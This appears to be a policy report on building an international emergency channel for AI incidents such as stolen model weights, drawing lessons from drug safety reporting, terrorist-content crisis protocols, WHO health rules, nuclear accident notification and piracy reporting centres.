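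Suppose a database has 40 million reports, of which 40,000 mention liver failure. That is one in 1,000. If 3,000 reports mention the new medicine, about 3 of them should mention liver failure by coincidence:

expected = (reports on the medicine × reports of the event) ÷ all reports = (3,000 × 40,000) ÷ 40,000,000 = 3

The database actually has 12. A common measure of the difference is the information component (IC):

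IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)) = log₂(12.5 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 1.84

An IC of 0 means the combination is as common as expected, and each additional point means a doubling. An IC of 1.84 therefore means about 3.6 times the expected number.

Adding 0.5 to both numbers prevents tiny counts from causing alarm. If analysts expected 0.01 reports and got one, the raw ratio would be 100, but the correction reduces it to about 3. Analysts also calculate a lower limit for the IC to allow for chance, and flag the combination if that limit is above 0. The formula in *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a group of diabetes drugs, gives a lower limit of about 0.86 for the 12 reports, so they count as a signal. The limit for the single report is about −2.2, so it would not be flagged.

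A signal doesn't prove that the medicine caused the liver failure. It also doesn't measure the risk to a patient, because the database has no record of the people who took the medicine and stayed well. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* lists several things that can distort such signals, including reporting habits, the illness the drug is meant to treat, and other medicines the patient takes. Doctors may have started reporting the problem more often after reading about it in the news.

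### How well the chain works

The system succeeds in collecting a large volume of reports. VigiBase had 42.4 million at the end of 2025, about 70% of which had arrived within roughly ten years (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*). EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts 1.77 million reports received that year on medicines already on sale, with 1,174 companies among the senders. EMA forwarded about 659,000 reports to the WHO.

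Companies also appear to be more punctual than national authorities. EMA's figures suggest that about 97% of companies' serious reports arrived within 15 days, compared with 86% of those from national authorities.

EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025 and sent only 33 of them, about 3%, to the agency's safety committee. The committee assessed 60 signals in total, including those from national authorities. By the end of the year, 26 had led to new warnings or advice in the product information.

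One of the 60 concerned a live vaccine against chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. Some elderly people had needed hospital treatment after vaccination. EMA says analysis of EudraVigilance data played a central role in assessing the signal, and the European Commission then started a formal review of the vaccine. This is a good example of the chain finding a danger that particularly affects one group of patients. It is weaker evidence of speed, because EMA doesn't give the time between the first report and the review.

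Companies have been much less useful at finding signals than at sending reports. From February 2018, a pilot scheme, which the EU has now ended, had them search EudraVigilance for signals involving selected substances and notify the authorities. They sent 61 notifications in almost eight years, of which the authorities considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Some of the rest may have described problems the authorities already knew about, but the result supports a division of labour in which companies report the facts and a public body looks for patterns across all the reports.

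#### Delay

A report of a serious suspected side effect can take 15 days to reach EudraVigilance. It may then wait for the next statistical summary of that substance, which EMA produces every one, three or six months. Assessment takes even longer. Of the 60 signals the committee took up in 2025, 21 were still open at the end of the year.

American rules let a distributor whose name is on the label send its reports to the drug's main manufacturer instead of the FDA, to avoid duplicates. The distributor has 5 days to do so and the manufacturer then has 15 days to report to the FDA, so a report can take up to 20 days to arrive.

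#### Missing reports

Companies must by law report the reactions they learn of, but reporting is mostly voluntary for doctors and patients, so nobody knows how many reactions go unreported. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, the WHO's African region supplies 1.6% of the reports in VigiBase and the Americas 44%, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres. Africans probably have more bad reactions to medicines than that share suggests. VigiBase is therefore best at finding dangers in the places that report most.

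#### Duplicates

A doctor and a patient may both report the same reaction, or one doctor may report it to both the company and the regulator. Panajotovikj and Mestres removed about 7% of VigiBase's reports as duplicates. Duplicates can create a false signal. If 5 of the 12 liver failure reports were copies, the lower limit of the IC would fall from 0.86 to about −0.2, and the signal would disappear.

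Software finds many duplicates, but it makes serious mistakes. Barrett and colleagues at the Uppsala centre tested a new method against one the centre has used for more than a decade. In one African country, the old method would have discarded 5,679 of 19,042 reports, and the new one 286. A doctor checked 15 of the pairs the old method had matched and found no true duplicates. The old method compared reports with global patterns, so ordinary reports from a country with different medicines looked like duplicates. Still, only about half of the drug reports the new method matches worldwide are real duplicates.

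Matching is hard partly because the copies of reports in VigiBase are anonymous and leave out details that national authorities have. If governments remove identifying details from AI reports before sending them abroad, those reports will be hard to match for the same reason.

### What an AI channel could copy

The short list of minimum facts is the most useful part to copy, with one change. The table applies the drug criteria to three possible AI reports.

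| Drug criterion | Hugging Face, 16 July | The developer, midnight on Friday | The hospital, noon on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adverse event | A break-in | Someone has copied the weights | The network is failing |
| A suspect product | An AI agent system, model unknown | Its own model | Unknown |
| An identifiable patient | Hugging Face itself | Nobody yet | The hospital |
| An identifiable reporter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

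Victims of an AI attack often can't name the model, whereas patients can usually name the medicine they took. Under the drug criteria, an official would set aside the reports from Hugging Face and the hospital until someone identified the product, and in July identifying it took several days. An AI form should therefore accept "unknown" in the model field. It should also accept reports with no victim, as drug regulators already do for near misses, such as a pharmacist's error that somebody catches before the patient takes the drug.

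The day-zero rule would settle some arguments about when a deadline starts. In the weekend theft, the minimum facts are complete only at midnight. If the provider already knew which machines hold the weights, day zero would arguably come six hours earlier. The earlier start might make developers reluctant to share this information, so the law should require them to.

Drug companies must also have contracts that set out which partner reports what and how quickly, though the company that holds the licence remains responsible. Developers and cloud providers could use similar contracts, but the cloud provider should also send its own notice to the authority. OpenAI's misreading of its first alert in June shows the risk of letting one company decide whether to report.

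Officials then need to recognise the two notices as one case. American drug reports carry a unique case number that stays the same in every follow-up. The cloud provider could create such a number at its first alarm and give it to the developer by phone. An official would then know that both reports described the same theft, even if they gave different times for it.

The legal duty on drug companies is also better designed than most AI reporting laws. An American company has to report a serious and unexpected event whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible, and under the regulation a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm. The company can therefore report the facts and leave the conclusion to others, which should shorten the argument with its lawyers. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to explain why an incident qualifies. Drug companies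 also face a much heavier penalty for failing to report, because the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval and so stop its sale. AI developers generally don't need approval to sell a model, so governments would have to find another penalty.

National authorities would have to filter AI reports earlier than they filter drug reports. EMA passes hundreds of thousands of reports to Uppsala and leaves most of the judgement for later, because a database can hold them all. But an international AI alert goes to a duty officer who may have to wake a minister. The national authority should therefore send only urgent reports and store the rest in the common format for later study.

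### Where the comparison fails

An AI emergency channel needs shorter deadlines than drug safety reporting. If the developer in the weekend theft had 15 days to report, it could do so about two weeks after the attack on the hospital and still be on time. Drug regulators don't rely on individual case reports for all urgent information. Under the ICH guideline, a company that makes an important safety discovery, for example in an animal study, should tell the authorities as soon as possible, even if it has no individual case to report. The WHO handles outbreaks under separate rules. AI similarly needs an emergency line separate from its case database.

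The statistics also need many similar events. The calculation is designed to ignore single reports, so it would never detect a single theft of model weights, and by the time there were 12 thefts, it would add nothing useful. The method could work for common harms, such as psychological harm to chatbot users. An authority could check whether users of one model report psychosis more often than users of others, provided it allowed for the effect of news coverage.

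Even then, the small number of developers would limit the comparison between reported and expected counts. The expected count is calculated from the whole database, including reports about the suspected product. If one model accounted for half of all reports, no type of harm could appear more than twice as common as expected for that model, even if it caused every case. This is rarely a problem for medicines, since 1,174 companies report. An authority that deals with half a dozen frontier developers would do better to have an expert read every serious report and make sure the expert knows whom to call at each company.

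## How companies and governments handle terrorist content in a crisis

When a gunman streams an attack online, technology companies have only minutes or hours to act before copies of the video spread widely, whereas a drug company has 15 days to report a serious reaction. Since 2019, companies and governments have built linked protocols for such attacks. These protocols are probably the closest existing model for an AI emergency channel, because in both cases private companies hold much of the evidence and the problem crosses borders immediately.

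### Christchurch, March 2019

On 15 March 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people in attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed 17 minutes of the violence live on Facebook. People viewed the stream about 4,000 times before Facebook removed it, according to the French Embassy in New Zealand's *Christchurch call*. By then, others had copied it. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. It also shared about 800 hashes, or digital fingerprints, with other companies, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Social networks withhold data on shooting video*.

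There were so many versions partly because people were trying to defeat the platforms' filters. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Case study response to Christchurch terror attack and the Christchurch Call* describes "concerted efforts" to subvert them. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern later said New Zealand had been "left scrambling" for days, according to the ministry's *Significant progress under Christchurch Call announced at UN Leaders Week*.

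Contacts between one government and one company were poorly suited to handling terrorist content in a crisis, because a call to Facebook did nothing about a copy on another site. Linking each of 50 governments to each of ten companies would also take 500 separate lines, whereas a shared hub would need 60.

### The industry's framework

The companies already had a joint body. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and its members shared hashes of terrorist material. After Christchurch, GIFCT added an emergency procedure, which it last revised in September 2025. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes three types of activation:

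- A Perpetrator Content Incident is for material that the attacker or an accomplice produced, such as a live stream of a murder.
- A Digital Footprint Incident is for an attacker who had a significant online presence but produced no media as part of the attack.
- An Incident Advisory is for events where the facts are very unclear, or which have no obvious end. GIFCT can change it to another type once it knows more.

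GIFCT does not rank these types, but until 2025 it had three ranked levels. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) lists strict conditions for the top level. A terrorist or mass violence event had to be ongoing, with video by the attacker or an accomplice that showed murder or attempted murder. The video also had to be on a member's platform, or so widely available that it would inevitably get there.

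GIFCT's Operating Board, on which member companies sit, must formally decide to declare a Perpetrator Content Incident. Staff then alert all members, the government of the affected country and an independent advisory committee, and members can add hashes of the material to a shared database. A member that finds a match on its own platform decides what to do under its own rules. GIFCT closes the incident when enough time has passed since the violence and members report fewer attempts to upload the material. It then holds a debrief with governments and civil society.

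In 2025, members told each other about 113 violent events, and GIFCT activated the framework for 14, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

### Halle and Buffalo

The first real test came on 9 October 2019, when a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, at about noon and killed two people nearby. He streamed the attack for 35 minutes on Twitch, Amazon's video platform. Five people watched live, and about 2,200 saw the recording before Twitch took it down half an hour later, according to The Washington Times (2019).

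According to GIFCT's (2019) timeline, its founding members were in touch by 14:00 German time. At 18:15 they learned that a video by the attacker was circulating on sites outside GIFCT. The board activated the protocol at 19:09, and GIFCT alerted the German government and Europol, the EU's police agency.

The board decided in less than an hour, but GIFCT took much longer to discover the video. If Twitch's account is right, Twitch had removed the recording about five hours before GIFCT learned of it, even though Twitch belonged to GIFCT through Amazon, as VOX-Pol's *What can we learn from the online response* notes. A moderator can delete a video without realising that anyone else needs to know. Similarly, OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed their first alert in June 2026.

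On 14 May 2022, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a predominantly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. His Twitch stream lasted less than two minutes, and at most 28 people watched it, according to *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a review by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. GIFCT activated its protocol at 4.52 p.m., a little over two hours after the shooting began, but millions of people still saw the footage.

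Part of the reason was technical. GIFCT admitted in its debrief that members could not yet share hashes of PDF documents or web links, although it had announced both capabilities the year before. The attacker's manifesto could therefore circulate as a document, and users could post links to copies of the video hosted on non-member sites.

The table lists these two cases alongside Memphis, for which GIFCT (2022) gives figures, and the German town of Schongau, which GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) covers.

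| Attack | Time from activation to close | Distinct items that members added |
|---|---|---|
| Halle, October 2019 | 22 hours | 36 videos |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | 26 hours | About 740 images and 130 videos |
| Memphis, September 2022 | 18 hours | About 49 videos and 1 image |
| Schongau, July 2026 | 23 hours | About 4 |

The last column counts different versions of the material. It doesn't show how many people saw them, so a low number may mean a good response or an attack that few people wanted to share.

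### The Christchurch Call protocol

In May 2019, Ardern and President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies. Its crisis protocol followed in September. Scoop's *Christchurch Call* says the protocol sets shared expectations about exactly whom to contact after another such attack.

Saltman's *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs* (2022) includes a New Zealand government-led comparison of the protocols. For the Christchurch Call's protocol to apply, the content must be linked to a suspected real-world terrorist or violent extremist attack. Officials then use a risk matrix to judge how fast the content is spreading, how many countries and companies it may affect, and therefore whether normal procedures can cope. For most governments outside the EU, the protocol was the only way to start a collective response.

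The Call lets each country set its own levels. New Zealand has three, based on the harm to New Zealanders and how widely the content spreads. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *How NZ responds to online crises* gives Christchurch as an example of the highest level, a crisis, and Halle as an example of the middle level, which means normal procedures plus extra monitoring. GIFCT had used its emergency protocol for Halle, so an international alert can evidently work even when recipients don't all consider the event equally serious.

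In Wellington in December 2019, companies, officials and civil society groups rehearsed the protocol using fictional attacks. The Christchurch Call's supporters updated it in 2021. Since May 2024, a non-governmental foundation has coordinated the Call's work, according to Scoop's *NZ/France PMs Announce Launch Of Christchurch Call Foundation*.

### The EU protocol and Europol

EU ministers adopted their own voluntary protocol in October 2019. The European Commission's *The revised EU Crisis Protocol* (2023) sets out four steps:

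1. Someone identifies a crisis, judging its geographical scope and how likely the content is to go viral.
2. An online service alerts Europol, the affected member states or both. Alternatively, Europol alerts the service. Europol and the member states then warn other services and any affected country outside the EU.
3. Europol sets up a coordination team. Police and companies exchange web addresses and hashtags, police refer content to platforms as they find it, and the participants keep a log.
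4. Everyone directly involved assesses the response together and writes a report.

Every party names a point of contact in advance. The outline has no separate rule for ending a crisis, so the coordinators presumably decide when to move on to the report. Companies should preserve the content they remove, because a court may need it or a user may appeal.

The second step matters most for AI. A company can itself alert either the police of an affected state or a single European agency, without first needing its competitors or its home government to agree.

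In March 2026, the EU replaced this protocol with the Online Crisis Response Framework. The framework is still voluntary, but it adds early warning alerts and puts more emphasis on protecting victims, according to the European Commission's *10th EU Internet Forum Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The announcement doesn't specify what would trigger an alert. If companies can send one before they are sure there is a crisis, it would resemble the short first notice that AI laws mostly lack.

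### The duty to report threats to life

The EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation, which has applied since June 2022, makes part of the European system compulsory. It is best known for removal orders, which a hosting company must obey within an hour. Under Article 14(5), a hosting company that becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life must also promptly inform the police or prosecutors in the member states concerned. If it can't tell which states those are, it must notify the contact point in the state where it has its main establishment or legal representative, and send the information to Europol.

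The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has a broader version that covers any suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen.

AI laws could copy the provision for a fallback recipient almost word for word. In the weekend theft, the developer does not know at midnight on Friday which country the thief will attack, so it would have to guess whom to contact under a rule that required it to inform "the state concerned".

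These duties also set the reporting threshold in law instead of leaving it to the company. Before the Canadian school shooting, OpenAI applied its own standard. Under the Digital Services Act, the test would have been whether the company had information that gave rise to a suspicion, though it is debatable whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

In the weekend theft, the reporting duty would help mainly on Sunday, when a cloud provider that found the stolen model attacking an EU hospital from its machines would probably have to report it. The duty would help less on Friday night, when there is a crime but it is hard to identify anyone whose life is in danger.

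### Criticisms of the protocols

For years, GIFCT's triggers were narrow, excluding bystander footage and, at the highest level, anything without video. The comparison in Saltman defends rare activation because people deciding quickly make mistakes that can affect users' rights. It also notes that by 2022 the protocols had produced few coordinated takedowns and were more useful for building relationships and keeping people informed.

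Activations are no longer rare. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 28 in 2026 up to 10 November, twice as many as in all of 2025. Ten were Perpetrator Content Incidents, the type with hash sharing. The other 18 were of the new types, which have looser criteria, so the revision has probably resolved the complaint that the triggers were too narrow. But with seven activations in October alone, members may pay less attention to each one.

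Outside scrutiny is weaker. After Halle, GIFCT and its members declined to say how many people had seen the footage or how many copies they had removed. The Otago Daily Times pointed out that the companies had promised "regular and transparent public reporting" after Christchurch. GIFCT now publishes an annual report and the times of each Perpetrator Content Incident, often within a day. It has also added two elected companies, Discord and Twitch, to its board. These are improvements, but outsiders still can't calculate what share of the copies a response caught.

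Civil society groups objected to the Call as well. Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that governments had drafted it in private. Ardern then met with such groups for several hours before the launch. According to EFF, an American digital rights organisation, the groups generally agreed that takedowns were not the answer and that governments should deal with the causes of extremism.

Companies can wrongly remove posts because a hash identifies a video but not the reason for posting it, and the same clip can be propaganda, journalism or evidence of a crime. GIFCT replies that a hash never triggers automatic deletion and that each company makes its own decision. That protects users only if companies review posts before deleting them, which is hard to do during a crisis. Members can also challenge each other's hashes, but by the end of 2025 only about 2% of the 2.4 million hashes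 in the database had any feedback, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the hashes are accurate.

Matching can also miss terrorist content, even on platforms run by founding members of GIFCT. Four days after the Halle attack, someone uploaded a propaganda video with a clip of the footage to YouTube, one of those members, and it stayed up for about 16 hours, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Clip from Halle Shooter’s Video Included in Neo-Nazi Propaganda Video on YouTube*.

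The most serious gap is probably membership. Ofcom concluded that the protocols had notably reduced the spread of attack footage since Christchurch, but that no single scheme could work across the internet unless smaller and newer services joined. GIFCT has grown to 39 members and gives applicants free help to meet its membership conditions, but X, formerly Twitter, left in 2025.

Voluntary schemes can't do much about sites whose operators don't want to join. After the attack on a San Diego mosque in May 2026, the recording appeared on a website called Watch People Die, according to ISD's *The San Diego mosque shooting and the rise of online subcultures*. Regulators can sometimes do more about such sites. Ofcom (2023) reported that BitChute, a small video platform that had hosted footage of the Buffalo attack, agreed to improve its safety measures after the regulator raised concerns. An AI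 emergency channel would have the same problem as voluntary schemes if a small cloud provider rented machines to anyone and ignored the channel's calls.

### What would work for the weekend theft

The developer should be able to start the process itself, as an online service can under the EU protocol. GIFCT's board can decide quickly because its members broadly agree about footage of a murder and are rarely to blame for it. A board of AI developers would have to vote on whether a competitor had suffered a disaster, or whether to admit that one of their own companies had.

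GIFCT's Incident Advisory is a good model for the first six hours. The unexplained data transfer could trigger an advisory at 18:00 on Friday, and the developer's confirmation at midnight would raise it to a full alert. Nobody would have to claim on Friday evening to know more than they did. GIFCT's members also start exchanging information before the formal decision, so a slow decision doesn't delay the rest of the response.

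GIFCT covers "mass violence" as well as terrorism because an attacker's motive is often unclear at first. Similarly, an AI alert about stolen model weights shouldn't have to wait until someone knows who took them or why.

The drills used for terrorist content would be easy to copy for AI emergencies. Europol and the Commission have rehearsed what happens when several crisis mechanisms start at once, according to Counter Terror Business' *Tabletop exercise to disrupt terrorist content online*. Several would normally start at once in the weekend theft, because the provider, the developer and the hospital would each alert someone different. A realistic exercise would begin at 7 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, with no warning to the duty officers.

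Other parts of this approach depend on the attack being public. GIFCT can learn of a shooting from the news and search for the video, and anyone who finds it can see what it shows. Nobody outside the two companies can learn of the theft that way. Hashes are also much less useful. A thief has no reason to upload the weights to a public platform, and the hospital would see only hostile traffic, which has no fixed fingerprint that identifies the AI model behind it.

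Fault is a bigger difference. In Buffalo, Twitch was hosting video of someone else's crime, and it could present its response as a success. The developer in the weekend theft would be reporting a failure of its own security, and the useful details would include trade secrets. GIFCT's record is therefore good evidence that competitors can cooperate within hours when a warning does little harm to the sender, but poor evidence that they would do so when the warning damages the sender.

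An AI alert may also have to stay open far longer than a GIFCT incident. GIFCT closed all four incidents in the table within about a day, because attempts to upload the footage had fallen. Stolen weights stay just as dangerous for as long as the thief has a working copy. Governments should set a date to review such an alert, and close it only when there is evidence that the copy is gone or no longer useful for an attack.

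## Reporting directly or through the home government

Under the EU's original protocol for terrorist content, an online service could alert Europol directly, without asking its home government. As of December 2026, no intergovernmental body appears to take emergency reports about AI from companies. In the weekend theft, the developer would have to tell US officials and rely on them to tell everyone else. Anyone who builds a wider channel has to decide whether companies should be able to use it directly.

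### State-routed, direct and mixed designs

In a state-routed design, the company reports to its home government, whose national contact point alerts other states. In a direct design, the company reports to an international alerting body, which alerts states. In a mixed design, the company either reports to its government and the body at the same time, or reports to its government first and goes to the body only if the government hasn't acted by a set time.

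| | Through the home government | Directly to an international body | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on one desk and on how long officials take to decide | Quick, unless the body has to wait for the state | About as fast as the quicker route, minus any waiting time |
| Verification | Officials may be able to demand the company's records | The body can question the company but can't compel it | The body can warn others while the government is still checking |
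| Legal authority | Officials can investigate and sometimes give orders | The body can only warn and advise | The powers stay with states |
| State consent | Built in | States must agree beforehand to let companies bypass them | States must accept a time limit |
| Confidentiality | Fewer foreign readers, but regulators at home may see the notice | Any member state may see it | More recipients, so more chances of a leak |
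| Abuse | A government can bury the warning, or exploit the flaw it describes | A member state can exploit the flaw, and the company can play down its own part | Harder to bury, no harder to exploit |

Five existing arrangements show how these designs behave in practice, though only three of them carry emergencies.

| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | Carries emergencies? |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | States to the WHO, which may also use unofficial reports | Yes |
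| Nuclear accident convention | States to other states, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yes |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators | Nuclear operators to one another | No, mainly lessons and reviews |
| Piracy Reporting Centre | Ships and their owners to a private centre | Yes |
| G7 reporting framework | AI companies to the OECD | No, only descriptions of their practices |

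### What the WHO can do when a state stays silent

The health regulations have states report to the WHO but also provide a way around a state that stays silent. Every country has a focal point that the WHO can reach at all times. The country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency, according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The assessment itself may take up to 48 hours, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, so a state can take three days to report without breaking the rules.

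The WHO may also use reports from other sources, which could include a company. It first has to ask the state concerned to verify the report, and the state has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information it has. If the state then turns down the WHO's offer to help assess the event, and the risk is large enough, the WHO "should" tell other states. The rule used the weaker "may" until amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025.

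Unofficial sources seem to be faster. According to *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, outbreaks between 1996 and 2006 became public about 10 days earlier on average when a non-governmental source reported them first, though the difference was not statistically significant.

States are slower to reply. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* found evidence of a response within 24 hours to only 8 of 13 verification requests in the WHO's Western Pacific region. The sample is tiny, but the WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) also mentions continuing delays in notification and verification in 2023. In May 2026, the health network Medicus Mundi International was still asking the WHO for more information about requests that states had not dealt with in time.

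Accepting reports from anyone also creates a lot of work. The WHO's regional office for the Americas screened about 1.64 million articles in eight and a half months, found 1,590 possible signals, and identified 22 that states needed to verify, according to PAHO (2024). Some of this checking prevents false alarms. Two unsubstantiated reports of smallpox were among 69 events that the WHO followed up in the late 1990s but left off its outbreak list, according to *Rumors of disease in the global village*.

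An AI body would need a similar but much faster filter. Hamblion, Saad and colleagues (2023), in *Global public health intelligence*, describe a typical case in which WHO staff notice a news article about a suspected cholera outbreak, confirm it the next day, and decide two or three days later to inform member states through a closed website. At that pace, the hospital in the weekend theft would hear about the stolen model a day or two after the attack. An AI body would also start without the kind of staff WHO has in 147 countries, territories and areas, who can help check a report locally.

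Two of the health rules would need to change for AI. The first lets the WHO pass unofficial reports on to states and keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified", which would deter most developers from reporting. AI reports should be confidential by default. The second gives the WHO's director-general and the affected state 48 hours to agree on whether an event is an international emergency before a committee procedure settles it, which is too slow for the weekend theft.

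### Nuclear accidents

The nuclear accident convention covers accidents at private facilities, but it makes the state with jurisdiction or control over the operator, rather than the company, responsible for the international alert. Under Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), that state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any country that the accident may physically affect. The IAEA then informs other countries. The duty begins when a release that could matter to another country is likely, even if no harm has occurred. Every contact point must be available continuously. The convention has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

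A state-routed system can therefore be fast in principle. Its weakness is that the convention gives the IAEA no procedure for acting on a company's report when the state has not reported.

Governments adopted the convention five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union announced the accident only two days after the explosion, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Neighbouring countries can measure fallout, which makes it hard for a government to hide a large nuclear accident for long. They have no instrument that detects copied model weights, so an AI convention needs a second source of reports more than the nuclear one did.

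Nuclear operators also founded their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. Members exchange lessons from accidents and near misses, and send engineers to review each other's plants, largely in confidence. Like the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, this is information sharing. Governments are still responsible for international alerts, and the association would be a poor precedent for replacing them in that role.

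### Ships under attack

Shipping has the closest precedent for direct reporting. The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), part of the International Chamber of Commerce, has run a 24-hour Piracy Reporting Centre since 1991. According to Maritime Cyprus' *ICC-IMB* (2025), a ship's captain or owner reports an attack to the centre, which asks the most suitable coastal authority to respond and broadcasts a free warning to other ships. The centre does not need any government's approval to send the warning.

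The workload is manageable. The centre handled more than 1,898 emails and calls in 2025, or about five a day, according to Riviera's *International Maritime Bureau (IBM) data showed 137 piracy and armed robbery incidents* (2026). An AI body that took reports only from known developers, cloud providers and testers would probably receive far fewer messages, and could avoid screening a million news articles.

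Asia also has a system, ReCAAP, that routes reports through governments. Ships report to coastal states or their flag state, and government focal points pass the reports to a centre in Singapore. The system works well where the local authority is alert. When robbers boarded the bulk carrier *Aliado* near Singapore in April 2026, the crew told Singapore's vessel traffic service. Officials there warned all ships in the strait, notified the navy and coast guard, and informed Indonesia, according to ReCAAP ISC's *Piracy and Armed Robbery Against Ships in Asia* (2026).

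Direct reporting works less well when nobody answers. On the night of 7 May, eight to ten men with long knives boarded the container ship *CNC Neptune* off Chittagong in Bangladesh. The crew tried to reach the Bangladeshi navy and port control but got no response, and the robbers left with 2,900 litres of paint. The crew could still report to Singapore, the ship's flag state, which shows the value of having a second recipient.

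Ships can report to either system, so neither has a complete record. ReCAAP counted 21 incidents in the Straits of Malacca and Singapore in the first half of 2026, while ICC's *Maritime piracy incidents fall to lowest since 1992, but risk remains* (2026) mentions only four boardings in the Singapore Straits for the same period. For 2025, the IMB counted 137 incidents worldwide, while IMO's *Reports on Acts of Piracy and Armed Robbery Against Ships* (2026), which draws on reports from states and several organisations, lists 171. Different definitions and areas may explain part of these gaps, but a mixed design for AI needs both desks to exchange every report.

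The International Maritime Bureau (IMB) complains that ships' crews report robberies late, even though they have little to be ashamed of. For AI developers, too, a convenient telephone number won't be enough without legal duties to report and legal protections for those who do.

### The G7 framework

AI companies already report directly to an international organisation, the OECD, but not about emergencies. Since 2025, the OECD has run a voluntary reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

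This shows that companies are willing to deal with an international body when they can choose their words and take their time. An official could also use the answers to check whether a developer has an incident team. But a developer couldn't use the questionnaire to report a theft urgently, because companies update it every year or so, the answers are public, and nobody is on duty to receive them.

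### A provider with ties to three states

The cloud provider has a harder choice than the developer if it operates across borders. For example, if the provider in the weekend theft has its headquarters in Japan, the unusual transfer involves a Japanese company, a data centre in Ireland and a customer in California.

The precedents would assign responsibility to different states. Under the health regulations, it would mostly fall to the state where the event happens, which is Ireland. Under the nuclear convention, it would fall to the state with jurisdiction or control, which could be Ireland, the United States or Japan, the provider's home country. If the US–China channel covers each side's own models, as early descriptions suggest, the United States would send the alert. Each of the three governments could reasonably expect one of the others to act.

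This problem is common in shipping. In April 2026, thieves boarded the *King Milo*, a ship registered in Panama, at an anchorage in Indonesia. The ship reported the incident to an Indonesian agency, and the report reached ReCAAP through Japan's focal point. In a similar public health case in May 2026, the United Kingdom notified the WHO and all other countries of a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. Cabo Verde helped evacuate three patients and the Netherlands received evacuees, according to Rev's *World Health Assembly in Geneva*. In both cases, one state passed on the information although several were involved.

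AI rules should do the same and require any government that learns of an emergency to report it, even if another government may already have done so. The health regulations partly impose this duty, since states should tell the WHO within 24 hours about certain risks they find outside their own territory. Duplicate notices cause little trouble if they share a case number, as drug safety reports do. States can then divide the work according to what each can do. For example, Ireland can secure the machines while the United States questions the developer.

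The direct design is much simpler for the provider. At 18:00 on Friday, the provider could send one advisory to one desk without first working out which of three governments is in charge.

### The case for going through governments

The best argument for reporting through the home government is that a warning between countries has consequences a company can't judge. After a theft, American officials may already be watching the thief, and an alert to 100 countries could tip the thief off. They may also know whether an attack on a hospital abroad would look like an act of war. Unlike a developer's incident lead, officials answer to elected leaders for such decisions.

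The developer is also poorly placed to judge its own incident. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, argues that a laboratory has the quickest access to the evidence but strong financial and reputational reasons to settle on a convenient account. Outside experts should therefore test that account, and officials should decide how to respond. This division is sensible, but Xiyue's timetable puts the decision to warn foreign counterparts 24 to 48 hours into the incident. If the clock starts at the developer's confirmation, the decision could come between 12 hours before the attack on the hospital and 12 hours after it.

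Washington would have further reasons to refuse direct reporting. A notice would reveal to rivals that a powerful American model is out of its developer's control and that the developer's defences have failed. The body's staff would come from many countries, possibly including China. The administration already opposes global governance of AI, and the United States has left the WHO, as Health Policy Watch notes. It is therefore unlikely to welcome a new body that American companies can contact without its permission.

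Beijing would probably object even more strongly, and is unlikely to let a company in Hangzhou tell foreigners at the same time as the Chinese authorities. Each side would also suspect that the other's companies send only what their government has approved. If American developers wrote candid notices and Chinese developers wrote censored ones, the United States would give away more information than it received.

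Karson and Koh prefer a bilateral line partly because a channel with fewer participants is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing agendas. They suggest that an American "AI Risk Reduction Center" could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI, which would put diplomatic and technical staff in the same office.

### The case for going direct

The main argument for direct reporting is that home governments have conflicts of interest. A government may want to protect a national champion, avoid embarrassment or keep a newly discovered flaw secret for its intelligence agencies to use. It may also warn its own hospitals first and delay warning those in other countries. A company that can report only to that government cannot know whether it passed the warning on.

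Communication lines between governments also tend to fail when relations are worst. Karson and Koh note that China cancelled several military dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, which left the defence telephone link effectively unusable. An international body could still pass a list of suspicious addresses to both governments.

The hospital's country has the most to gain, because it may have no direct channel to the US government. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, also favours more than one recipient, with developers reporting safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Its argument is about better risk management in general, but it applies more strongly when one recipient may be asleep.

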